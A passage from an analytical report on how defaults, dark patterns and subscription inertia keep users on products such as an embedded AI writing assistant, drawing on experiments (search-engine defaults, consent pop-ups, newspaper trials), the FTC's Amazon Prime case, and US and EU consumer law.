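| Same as the decider's | 98% | 90% |
| Half of the setters selfish | 75% | 74% |
| Selfish | 56% | 58% |

The model predicts that 100%, 75% and 50% of the defaults will be honest, which is close to what the setters did. The selfish setters chose red 93% of the time. Conscience seems to explain the few black defaults they set, because setters who scored higher on a personality test of honesty were more likely to pass on a hint of black, while those with better maths grades were not.

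Much of the 58% acceptance rate for selfish defaults is coincidence rather than misplaced trust. Someone who ignored the default and went by her own cards would still agree with a red default about half the time. Foolscap's retention figure has the same problem, since it includes subscribers who would have chosen the assistant anyway.

When the default contradicted their own cards, deciders with strong evidence, such as four black cards and one red, almost always opted out, whoever had set the default. In these rounds, deciders with moderate evidence, such as three black and two red, should have ignored a selfish setter's default, but they followed it about 20% of the time. They lost points by following too often, most clearly when their own information was about as good as the setter's. Deciders with no useful evidence gained from defaults even when the setter was selfish, because some selfish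 setters were honest.

If the same pattern holds for software, the subscribers most at risk are those who have tried the assistant a few times, were mildly unimpressed, and conclude that the company must know better. Complete beginners are less at risk, as is the lawyer who knows exactly why she wants the assistant gone.

The laboratory setting helped deciders work out setters' motives. The instructions explained what setters could earn, and after every round the deciders saw all nine cards and both players' payoffs. Acceptance of selfish defaults declined over the 50 rounds, which suggests that the feedback helped. Foolscap's subscribers don't see the company's accounts, and they get no regular feedback on whether they would have written a better letter alone. They may well be worse than the students were at discounting a selfish default.

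In the 2025 published version, Altmann and colleagues report the same general relationships and add an experiment in which people followed defaults more readily than equally informative advice. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald preregistered the experiment in *Defaults vs. Direct Advice* (2018). They planned to have 576 people play a simple two-player game of the same sort, in which the first player would either set a default or send a message, depending on the condition.

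A default seems to influence people beyond the advice it implies, perhaps because keeping it requires no further decision. *Default as advice?* supports this with a Dutch experiment in which 1,076 people made hypothetical choices about their pension funds' policies. Preselecting an option raised the share of people who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points, from a baseline between 45% and 50%. When the researchers removed the suggestion that the preselected option was advice, preselection still raised the share by 11 to 22 points.

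An experiment with real salaries suggests what that other influence might be. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani randomly varied the terms of a savings account for employees in Afghanistan. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% match on employees' savings. Further experiments traced most of the effect not to trust in the employer but to people giving too much weight to the present and finding it tiring to think through the different ways of saving.

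So a company can keep people who don't trust it. This may be why defaults still work on consumers, even though the survey by Altmann and colleagues found that consumers commonly suspect a strategy behind defaults.

### Why telling people about the default changes little

Foolscap's maker could try to remedy the default's influence by displaying a notice saying, "We switched the assistant on because most people keep what they are given," but this might not work. Earlier research had shown that pointing out a default, and explaining what would happen if people did nothing, did not weaken it. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) tested whether people also needed to know how defaults bias choices. In seven experiments, disclosure changed how fair people thought a default was, but not how strongly it influenced them.

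Warning people about a bias doesn't tell them how to correct for it. Even if the notice convinces a subscriber that the default has pushed her towards the assistant, she still has to work out what she would have wanted without the push, and she has no more time to do so than before.

Disclosure might even help the company. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* draws on older social psychology research in which speakers were more persuasive when they seemed to be arguing against their own interest. A company that says, without being asked, that a default is meant to influence people can seem candid, and so more trustworthy. But a platform gives up little or nothing by explaining why the assistant is on, so the explanation is a much weaker signal of good intentions than asking users what they want.

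Setters in the card game knew how to use a default, but people often don't. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes a series of studies by Zlatev and colleagues in which participants wanted other people to choose a particular outcome and could make it the default. They did so only about half the time, no better than chance, and executives and medical students did no better than anyone else. A single designer who leaves a switch on may therefore have no strategy. That innocent explanation is harder to believe of a large software company, which can count how many people keep a feature under each setting instead of relying on intuition.

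### Paying people to try another search engine

Search engines are the closest well-studied parallel to an embedded assistant. A browser comes with one already set, most people keep it, and the company behind it profits when they do. Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. It also maintains that people use it because it is good and that a rival is only a click away, which could be true even though it pays to be the default.

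For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop internet users in the United States to find out how much each explanation matters. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches. The researchers assigned participants to a control group or one of three treatments.

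| Treatment | What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Active Choice | Asked which search engine people wanted, and helped them set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Switch Bonus | Offered $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked which engine people wanted | 58% switched, and 33% of those chose to keep Bing |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those who switched still used Bing after two months |

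In the Active Choice condition, researchers asked people which search engine they wanted and handled any switch for them. Almost all Google users stayed with Google, while 14% of Bing users switched to it. Taken alone, the Google result suggests that the default hardly mattered, because people already had the search engine they wanted.

The Switch Bonus group was offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks. The 58% who accepted then faced the same question, and a third of them kept Bing with no further payment. People who accepted probably cared less about Google than those who refused, so their rate can't be compared directly with the Active Choice group's. But even if everyone who refused stayed with Google, about 19% of those offered the money chose Bing, compared with 1.2% of the Active Choice group. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the outset, so the two weeks of using Bing must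 account for most of the gap.

Participants' explanations fit this. Of those who actively kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Their ratings of Bing's quality rose by 0.6 standard deviations. Being the default had protected Google mainly by keeping people from finding out what Bing was like.

People in the Default Change group agreed to use Bing for two days. From the third day they could return to Google, but the researchers did not ask them to choose again. Of those who had switched, 66% were still using Bing after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked those who stayed why, 38% said that they preferred Bing, and 42% said that they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

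Out of every 100 people who made the switch, roughly 17 were still using Bing because they liked it and 19 because they hadn't got round to leaving. These people knew their search engine had changed, had been paid to change it, had recently gone through the steps for changing it, and saw the results every time they searched.

### What it means that a third of users are inattentive

The researchers estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive. This figure comes from a model, not a survey. In the model, people may keep a default for three reasons: they believe the alternative is worse, they find switching more trouble than the improvement is worth, or they aren't considering the choice at all, and so stay even if they would strongly prefer the alternative.

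The treatments separate the effects of switching effort, inattention and beliefs. An active choice removes the effort and inattention but leaves beliefs unchanged, so the 1.2% result shows that beliefs alone were enough to keep nearly all of Google's users. A trial followed by an active choice also changes beliefs. The Default Change group got the trial but wasn't asked to choose afterward, so effort and inattention could still influence which search engine they used.

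The researchers varied the payment to measure how strongly people felt, which helps distinguish the trouble of switching from inattention as reasons for keeping a default. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, $10 raised it to 64%, and $25 only to 74%. Many people were close to indifferent, and a substantial minority cared a lot. A little trouble keeps only nearly indifferent people on a default, while inattention keeps people of every kind there, including those who would have refused $25.

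The model fits the data best when switching costs are negligible and 34% of users are inattentive. If a company moved 1,000 people to a search engine they all disliked and never mentioned it again, about 340 would stay on this estimate, even though leaving was easy. Inattention could also partly explain why employees in Goldin and Reck's retirement data behaved as if opting out cost them around $2,000, since people who aren't thinking about a choice keep the default even when switching is easy.

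The 34% applies to desktop search over two months, among people who take online surveys and who were better educated and richer than American adults in general, so an outsider could not assume the same figure for Foolscap. The researchers disclose that three of them have worked at Microsoft Research, one has done litigation consulting for Google, and Microsoft supplied Bing's data.

Results could differ on phones, and *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment that would measure the difference. It has fifteen conditions, nine of them on iPhones, where a small automated program can change the default search engine directly. Some participants pick from a list of five engines, some from the same list with Google at the bottom, and some from a list without Google. Others have DuckDuckGo, a smaller rival, set for them. A second phase checks whether the changes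 lasted. The paper dates from September 2025, while data collection was under way, and reports no results. The experiment would test both of Allcott and colleagues' main findings in a setting where changing a default may be more awkward, and where the researchers don't have to walk each person through it.

### What a retention figure can show

The search experiment suggests that people may keep an embedded assistant for different reasons. Critics who say people keep it only because it was already on may be overlooking those who tried it, found it better than they expected, and now want it. But high retention may also include many people who would leave if asked, which is a problem for companies that cite it as proof of satisfaction.

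An active choice at the beginning doesn't show whether people would want the assistant after using it. If Foolscap's maker had asked subscribers at the start, many might have refused an assistant they would have come to like, just as Google's users refused Bing. The most informative test compares answers given before and after use. In an invented example, Foolscap's maker picks three random groups of subscribers. It asks the first group whether they want the assistant before they have seen it, switches it on for the second and asks them after two months, and switches it on for the third and never asks.

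| | Say yes before trying it | Say yes after two months | Still have it after two months if nobody asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant that wins people over | 20% | 70% | 85% |
| An assistant that does not | 20% | 25% | 85% |

The company could truthfully report 85% retention for both assistants. People who would say no if asked account for 15 of those 85 points with the first assistant and 60 with the second. Only the middle column distinguishes the two cases, and only the company can easily produce those figures.

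Allcott and colleagues' simulations suggest that this kind of delayed question can also be good policy. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points but cost each consumer $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay on Bing. Showing a choice screen when people first install Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 points. Starting everyone on Bing and showing a choice screen later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before.

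People can't judge an assistant they haven't tried, so a company that sincerely believes in its assistant has a reasonable case for switching it on without asking, provided it later asks users whether they want to keep it. If the company never ends the trial, it keeps users who aren't paying attention along with those who have come to like the assistant, and a company whose assistant serves the platform would be glad to have both. Either kind of company would expect high retention, so the retention rate alone is very weak evidence of which kind it is. Published results from asking users after the trial would be much stronger evidence.

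People's preferences after using a default need careful interpretation. More than half of the people who kept Bing had got used to it, which doesn't quite mean they found it better. In the Afghan experiment, automatic enrolment changed employees' attitudes to saving and made them more likely to actively choose to save. Few would object to that, because savings accounts are probably good for most people. But after an assistant has written a person's letters for two months, she may prefer to keep it partly because writing without it has become harder.

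Retention is also a poor measure of quality. For some of the Google users offered $10, the browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, putting the most relevant last. People noticed and rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, although the data are compatible with a fall of up to 9 points. If people will put up with reversed search results, an assistant could probably become somewhat worse, or begin to favour the company's own templates, without a noticeable drop in retention.

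A low number of complaints about a default doesn't prove that people are content with it. Before the 2020 American election, several campaigns added pre-ticked boxes to their donation pages that turned a single gift into a weekly one. Because they did so at different times, researchers could compare campaigns before and after the change. According to a summary on the website Deceptive Patterns, the boxes brought in over $43 million more in donations and almost $3 million more in refund requests. Donors asked for only about seven cents of each extra dollar back. But the boxes increased only weekly donations, which suggested to the researchers that many donors never meant to give weekly. Those donors presumably shared the campaigns' goals, but the campaigns still exploited their inattention.

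None of these experiments randomly assigned people to have an AI assistant switched on or off, so applying the results to assistants takes some judgment. People who search the web have to use some search engine, and those switched to Bing used it several times a day. Subscribers can leave an assistant unopened in a side panel for a year. Those who ignore it have less reason to remove it and less chance to learn whether it is any good, and both would make retention even less informative than it was for Bing.

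Counting only the people who use the assistant, rather than everyone who has it, leaves out those who ignore the panel but includes those who opened it by mistake, as Notion's users could by pressing the space bar. It would be more useful to count people who returned to the assistant on several days and kept the text it wrote. Even then, only a comparison with similar subscribers who started without the assistant would show how many had found something they wanted.

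## Measured effects of making refusal or cancellation harder

The people who stayed on Bing in the search experiment could have left in a few clicks. A company that profits when people stay can also make leaving harder, and several studies have measured the effect. Their results show how tempting it is for the maker of an embedded assistant to do the same.

### Obstructing a refusal

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, or makes it harder for them to choose what they want. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested a mild and an aggressive set of dark patterns on a representative sample of American consumers. Participants answered a survey about privacy and then read that they would be enrolled in a data protection plan, which would be free at first and billed monthly later. The plan did not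 exist, but participants had no reason to suspect this.

The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". People who chose the second had to click a button stating that they did not want to protect their data, then give a reason. In the aggressive version, those who still refused also had to view screens about identity theft that they could not skip for several seconds, then answer a confusingly worded question about whether they really meant to decline.

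In the control group, 11.3% accepted the plan. The mild version raised this to 25.8% and the aggressive version to 41.9%. More than half of those who accepted in the mild version therefore did so because of the design. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones. A higher monthly price did not significantly reduce acceptance, which suggests that many people clicked to get past the screens without weighing the offer.

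The aggressive version made people angry, and more of them abandoned the survey. The mild version provoked no such backlash, and Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that companies could profit substantially from designs like it. But they measured reactions within minutes, and the participants had no ongoing relationship with a company that they could end. In a second experiment, which tested the techniques separately, obstruction, hidden information and trick questions were especially effective.

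Consent pop-ups on websites allow a simpler comparison, because researchers can change a single button. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 40 people, using a browser extension that displayed different pop-ups on sites they visited. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen, so that people had to open a second screen to refuse, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Consent did not differ between pop-ups that blocked the page and those that sat at its edge. The sample was small, and few people think hard about a cookie notice, so the figure may not apply to decisions they care about.

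If the 22-percentage-point effect carried over to Foolscap, moving the "No" button to another screen would earn the platform $660,000 a month, or nearly $8 million a year. This assumes a million subscribers and a gain of $3 a month from each one who keeps the assistant.

The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later experiment by Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra, partly to test whether distraction makes people easier to manipulate. They asked participants to choose the most private settings they could on a mock video-streaming site. Obstruction, preselected options, confusing wording and nagging (repeating a request until the person agrees) led people to give up information even when they understood the task. The "Maybe later" buttons that Beignon and colleagues found on AI features make nagging possible, since a subscriber who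 can only postpone can expect to be asked again.

### What unwanted subscriptions earn

Companies also profit from people who keep paying for something they no longer want. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses bank card replacements to distinguish satisfied subscribers from forgetful ones. When a card expires or is lost, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep the service, so doing nothing that month leads to cancellation instead of renewal.

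Einav and colleagues followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular American services, which they could not name under their data agreement. About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. Those subscribers could already have cancelled at any time, so the increase suggests that many no longer wanted the service enough to choose it.

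Some people might instead have moved the subscription to another card, but they had not generally stopped using the replacement card, since spending on groceries and petrol with it quickly returned to its old level. Others might have liked the service but found it a nuisance to enter the new card number. About a fifth of the accounts that dropped a service for at least two months came back to it within the study period, so not every lapse was a deliberate decision to leave for good.

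Because the researchers could not separate forgetfulness from hassle in the data, they built a model of each. In the first, subscribers think about a service only in some months, and cancel when they notice it is no longer worth the price. The best estimate is that they think about it in 18% of months, or about once every five or six months. In the second, they think about it every month but keep an unwanted service until it bothers them more than cancelling would.

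Compared with a world without inertia, inattention raised the services' revenue by 87% on average, and switching costs raised it by 120%. One service gained 14% from inattention, while another gained 230% because its typical subscriber stayed 14.2 months but would have stayed 3.9 months if fully attentive. In the 2023 version of the paper, Einav and colleagues also found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which they treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

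Ordinary automatic renewal was enough to produce these effects, although some of the services may also have obstructed cancellation. In the model, making subscribers actively renew every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the paper, Strulov-Shlain concludes that much of the sellers' income comes from people who would rather not be their customers, but he adds that the right remedy depends on why they don't cancel.

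### Customers who see it coming

Einav and colleagues' estimates treat the set of subscribers as fixed. If customers expect to forget to cancel, some will never subscribe, and the seller will lose revenue that its records of existing subscribers don't show. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) report an experiment that counts these missing customers.

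In 2018, a large European newspaper showed randomly varied trial offers to about 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall. Trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. Some ended automatically unless the reader renewed. Others became paid subscriptions, at €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that, unless the reader cancelled by phone, letter, email or a contact page. The researchers tracked every kind of subscription these readers bought, including ones outside the experiment, until April 2020.

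| Outcome | Automatic renewal compared with automatic cancellation |
|---|---|
| Readers who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Days subscribed in the first months after the trial | 20% to 38% more |
| Readers who subscribed at any time | 23% fewer |
| Total revenue per reader | About 2.5 cents more, but indistinguishable from chance by month 16 |

The researchers roughly estimate that automatic renewal deterred as many people as a €4 increase in the trial's price would have. Many readers evidently foresaw that they might not get round to cancelling.

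Those who took the offer anyway behaved much like the subscribers in the American card data. Someone who wanted to leave had an estimated 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month. At that rate, 38% of unwilling subscribers would still be paying after six months and 14% after a year. Among people who had taken a two-week paid trial, only about half of those whose subscriptions renewed automatically visited the site in the following two weeks, compared with 91% of those who actively renewed. These groups were small, with 85 and 75 people.

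The two studies are therefore compatible. Inertia is strong among people who already have a subscription, but they are not typical of everyone who saw the offer. A manager who looked only at conversion from trial to paid subscription would see a rate 1,200% higher under automatic renewal and might consider it a success, but that figure would leave out the readers who declined the offer.

Miller and colleagues estimate that about 46% of readers are prone to inertia and that more than nine in ten of those know it. Under other definitions of the sample, the share who know it falls to 83%. In the model, people are either fully aware of their inertia or wholly unaware of it, so someone who expects to cancel a month late and then takes a year fits neither type. The researchers also find signs of resentment. Long after the trial, when both groups faced the same terms, some probable heavy readers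 who had seen the automatic renewal offer were still staying away. The estimated effect of this resentment is only about three cents a month and could be close to zero.

*Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) describes the same two forces in a theoretical model. A firm has a reason to lengthen a free trial because people lose track of a distant deadline, but customers who know this about themselves value the offer less, which is a reason to shorten it.

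### Whether markets punish sticky terms

The newspaper lost almost a quarter of its potential subscribers by using automatic renewal, but it did not lose subscription revenue over the 20 months because early gains offset later losses. A company that compared the two offers on three months of revenue would have chosen automatic renewal, and even after 20 months it would have had no clear financial reason to regret that choice. The revenue figures exclude lost advertising and the effects of a smaller readership, which could make automatic renewal the worse choice.

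The best contract for a company depends on what it is trying to maximise. Miller and colleagues simulated offering each reader whichever contract best served the newspaper's goal. A large majority of readers got automatic renewal when the goal was revenue, but only a small minority did when the goal was the number of subscribers. Lenient terms therefore don't prove goodwill, since a newspaper could offer contracts without automatic renewal purely to increase its audience.

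Companies that embed assistants mostly avoid the punishment the newspaper suffered. The newspaper's readers saw the terms before signing up and could close the page. Foolscap's subscribers signed up for a word processor, and when the assistant arrives, they already have documents in the program and a card on file, with no offer to turn down. They are more like the subscribers in the card data, whose inertia roughly doubled what the seller earned.

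Customers may still punish the company. New ones may read about the assistant and buy a different word processor, and existing ones may refuse the company's next product. Both depend on a rival worth using, and on people seeing the nuisance as a sign of how the company treats its customers. Miller and colleagues suggest that a business that can credibly promise easy cancellation and timely reminders might gain customers and revenue. A free exit would then pay for itself by attracting people who know they are forgetful, but only if they hear about it before they choose a product.

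### How firms tighten and loosen defaults

Defaults differ in strength partly because firms try to strengthen or weaken them. In the law review article *When Nudges Fail*, Willis (2013) describes an experiment in which a default had little or no effect on participants' choices. Opting out was easy, free and obvious, participants had to decide on the spot, and they had no reason to read the default as advice. On this account, much of a default's effect comes from the circumstances in which it is presented, such as how hard it is to opt out.

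Willis groups the methods firms use by how they work. Some make leaving laborious, as when people can subscribe online in minutes but must spend an hour on the phone to cancel. Others undo a customer's choice. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 8 let people block tracking by advertisers, but they had to turn blocking back on every time they started the browser. Still others make the decision tiring or worrying. Facebook's privacy controls once had 50 buttons and 170 options, and Facebook labeled its own preferred settings "recommended". Willis interprets the number of options as a way to discourage changes, though a company could also end up with that many by responding to complaints that it offered too few.

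The same firms can make a default easy to leave when they profit from customers leaving it. Banks charge overdraft fees for covering payments larger than a customer's balance. At the banks American regulators studied, the median debit card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. A rule that took effect in 2010 barred banks from charging these fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-off card purchases unless the customer had agreed to the coverage. Regulators made "no coverage" the default because research on retirement savings had shown that most people keep the default.

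Banks that wanted overdraft fees removed almost every obstacle to agreeing. They posted customers stamped reply cards with a single box to tick and let them agree by pressing a button at cash machines. Some blocked access to online banking until customers clicked yes or no, so they had to make a choice instead of staying with the regulators' default. Banks also telephoned people who often overdrew. In advertisements, they urged customers not to "lose" their protection, which made accepting the coverage feel like keeping things as they were.

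Some people also agreed because they were confused. In surveys of people who had agreed, almost half said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Six in ten wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, but no such fee existed. Consumer groups that opposed overdraft fees ran these surveys, but the misunderstandings are plausible given how complicated the rule was.

By the end of 2010, 15% of all account holders at a set of large banks had agreed to overdraft coverage. Among those who overdrew most, 45% had agreed, and the highest rate for this group at any one bank was 66%. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers. Willis concludes that the default failed dramatically to protect the people it was meant for.

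That verdict is a little too strong. More than half of the heaviest users at those large banks had not agreed to overdraft coverage by the end of 2010, and some of those who had may have wanted it. Willis also cites an estimate that overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, but that total includes fees on cheques and regular payments, which the rule did not cover, so revenue from the fees it did cover probably fell more steeply. The episode does show that a determined company can weaken a default it dislikes while largely obeying the law. If a rule required assistants to start switched off, a company could weaken it in a similar way by prompting subscribers to turn the assistant on each time they opened a document.

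### From motive to intent

A large effect proves that a company has something to gain from obstruction, but not that it obstructed anyone for that reason. None of these experiments measures how often user-serving and platform-serving companies obstruct users for gain.

Obstructing cancellation can be stronger evidence that a company disregards its users when it gains little money from doing so than when it gains a lot. In the earlier Foolscap example, making cancellation prohibitively difficult was worthwhile for any company whose alignment weight, μ, was below b/5, where b is the company's monthly gain in dollars from each subscriber who stays. If that gain is $1, only a company with a μ below 0.2 would obstruct cancellation, but if it is $5, any company with a μ below 1 would.

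Obstruction can also appear without anyone planning it. If Foolscap's maker routinely tests two versions of its settings page and keeps whichever one retains more subscribers, the switch may be very hard to find after twenty tests, even though no designer set out to hide it. The company would still be responsible for choosing retention as its measure of success and for not checking whether the subscribers it retained were glad to stay. That is a different failing from deliberately trapping them, but the settings page would look the same in both cases.

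Evidence of intent has to come from inside the company or from patterns that innocent explanations don't fit. Internal documents can supply it, as in the American case over Amazon's cancellation process. In the overdraft case, bank employees said they were required to use deceptive sales tactics, and at least one institution paid staff a bonus for signing up customers who had overdrawn before. Making the profitable choice easier than the unprofitable one can also be evidence of intent. If a company lets people turn an assistant on from any page but off only from a menu four levels down, it has shown that it knows how to make the setting easy to reach.

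## US and EU rules on dark patterns and how they are enforced

Most American and European rules on dark patterns depend on how a design is likely to affect users, or on whether it has a feature the law requires. Regulators therefore seldom have to prove why a company made a product hard to leave, and motive matters mainly when an authority sets the penalty.

### Deception and unfairness in American law

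The broadest US rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that would affect their choice. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove intent under either test.

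A default can be deceptive even when the company discloses it. In *FTC v. AMG Capital Management*, an online lender's agreement stated in a prominent box that someone who borrowed $300 would repay $390. Small print underneath made renewal the default, so a borrower who did nothing would keep paying new charges, for a total of $975. The lender argued that the terms were accurate, but in 2018 a federal appeals court held that the agreement was deceptive because of the impression it gave as a whole.

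FTC staff applied section 5 to interface design in a 2022 report, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*. Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Releases Report on Dark Patterns* (2022) lists the report's four categories: designs that create false beliefs, hide or delay important information, lead to unauthorised charges, or undermine privacy choices. When it announced the report, the FTC compared these designs with older sales tricks, such as pre-checked boxes and confusing cancellation policies, but noted that online companies can experiment to find which work best. The report gives the staff's views and did not create a new offence.

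In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, in the same lender's case, that the FTC could not recover customers' money for Section 5 violations under the part of the Act it had been using. This made a narrower law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), more useful to the agency. Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026) describes ROSCA as the centre of the FTC's recent enforcement on subscriptions.

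ROSCA governs online sales with a "negative option", in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. The seller must disclose all material terms before taking the customer's billing information, get her express informed consent before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges. A company can break these rules without meaning to, but the FTC must show that the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful to win a civil penalty in court. If Foolscap's maker switched on its assistant at no extra charge, ROSCA would not apply to the assistant, even if it were hard to remove.

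### FTC v. Amazon

In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery, video and other benefits. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their informed consent and deliberately made cancelling complicated.

Many people saw Amazon's Prime offer while buying something else. At checkout, a page showed them a large button for free delivery with Prime, which also signed them up for the subscription. The option to refuse was less prominent and, in some versions, required them to state that they did not want free shipping. B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case* reports that the FTC also argued that Amazon often showed people a button to complete an order without telling them it would start a subscription.

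Enrolling took one or two clicks. According to the complaint, cancelling online took six clicks across four pages, which presented fifteen options. A subscriber first had to find the membership page and press "End Membership". The button opened a page reminding her of the benefits she had used, without ending the membership. The next page offered her other prices or payment plans. On the last page she could pause the membership, ask for a reminder or set it to end later, and only one option ended it immediately. Links along the way led out of the process, and anyone who followed one had to start again.

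Amazon staff called this process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Business Insider, which obtained internal documents, reported in 2022 that cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced it. The FTC's evidence included one employee's remark that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and another's description of unwanted subscriptions as an unspoken cancer. The agency also argued, according to B99.9 FM, that Amazon had rejected or delayed changes that would have made cancelling simpler. These documents matter more than the name, which could have been a joke, because they suggest that people inside the company knew about the problem and that managers had solutions available.

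Amazon replied that customers saw the terms before it charged them and could cancel easily online, by phone or by live chat. It called occasional frustrations unavoidable in a programme as large as Prime. That is a reasonable defence of a few confusing pages, and some subscribers may have welcomed a cheaper plan, but it does not explain why Amazon simplified cancellation in Europe first. In July 2022, after complaints from consumer groups, Amazon agreed with the European Commission to let EU customers cancel in two clicks. According to the US complaint, Amazon changed the American process in about April 2023. It had by then offered the shorter process in the EU for about nine months, so it cannot have kept the longer one in the US because a shorter one was too difficult to build.

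The FTC's *Stipulated Final Order* records that the court ruled before trial, on 17 September 2025, that ROSCA covers Prime, that Amazon violated it by obtaining billing information before disclosing all the material terms, and that two executives had authority to control the enrolment and cancellation processes. The court left the dispute over cancellation for the jury. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the trial began on 22 September and the parties settled on its fourth day. The jury therefore never decided whether six clicks counted as a simple way to cancel.

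Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. The two executives paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years. PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* reports automatic refunds of up to $51 for certain people who joined between June 2019 and June 2025, and a claims process for more than 30 million others. To qualify for an automatic refund, a customer must have used no more than three Prime benefits in any twelve-month period. The order thus treats low use as a sign that someone may not have wanted the subscription.

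The settlement also regulates how customers decline and cancel Prime. Amazon must provide a clear and conspicuous button for declining Prime, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). The FTC adds that customers must be able to cancel by the method they used to sign up, in a process that is not "difficult, costly, or time-consuming". Amazon must also pay for an independent supervisor of the refunds. The company told Axios that it had already made the required changes, in some cases years earlier.

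Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement averages about $83 per customer across 30 million customers, less than six months of membership at the US price of $14.99 a month. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much the disputed designs earned, so the settlement may not have cost the company more than it gained from them.

### The "click to cancel" rule

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up, for almost every kind of subscription that renews unless the customer objects. The rule would have spared the FTC from arguing about what "simple" means in each case.

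The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in July 2025, days before companies had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The law requires that analysis for rules with an annual economic effect above $100 million. The court did not decide whether requiring easy cancellation was sensible. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the decision restored the original 1973 rule, which covers only "prenotification" plans. For example, a book club announces its next selection, then sends it with a bill to every member who doesn't refuse it in time.

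The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking on 11 March 2026 with an advance notice inviting comments by 13 April. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the FTC included no draft rule and asked whether a new one is needed at all. This is the earliest formal stage, and the agency must still publish a proposal and take comments on it before a new rule can bind anyone. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026) criticises the earlier version for reaching well beyond cancellation, since it would have let the FTC seek penalties for misrepresentations unrelated to a subscription's renewal terms.

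ROSCA still requires a simple way to stop charges, and many states have their own automatic renewal laws, so the failure of the rule did not make Iliad lawful. But the US has no national standard that companies or their customers could use to judge a cancellation process without going to court.

### Unfair practices and manipulative interfaces in the EU

The nearest European counterpart to section 5 of the FTC Act is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers practices before, during and after a sale by any trader who targets consumers in the EU. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to significantly distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive also prohibits misleading omissions and aggressive practices, and lists some practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The Commission's 2021 guidance confirms that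 a dark pattern can break these rules even if the trader did not intend it.

In deciding whether a commercial practice is aggressive, courts in the EU must consider any "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" to ending a contract or switching to another product. Six pages urging a customer not to cancel could be such a barrier. This rule does not cover a fee written into the contract, but a court might still strike out the fee under the separate directive on unfair contract terms.

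The Consumer Rights Directive is stricter about some paid defaults. A trader who adds an extra charge through a pre-ticked box must refund it, even if the customer could have unticked the box. This rule applies to charges added before the customer is bound by the contract, so it protects someone joining Foolscap better than it protects an existing subscriber whose plan changes.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, seems broader. It forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But two limits narrow it considerably. It applies only to services that store users' content and share it with the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it doesn't cover an ordinary word processor. And, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness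 Act* (2026) explains, it excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law already covers, which include much of what companies do to their customers.

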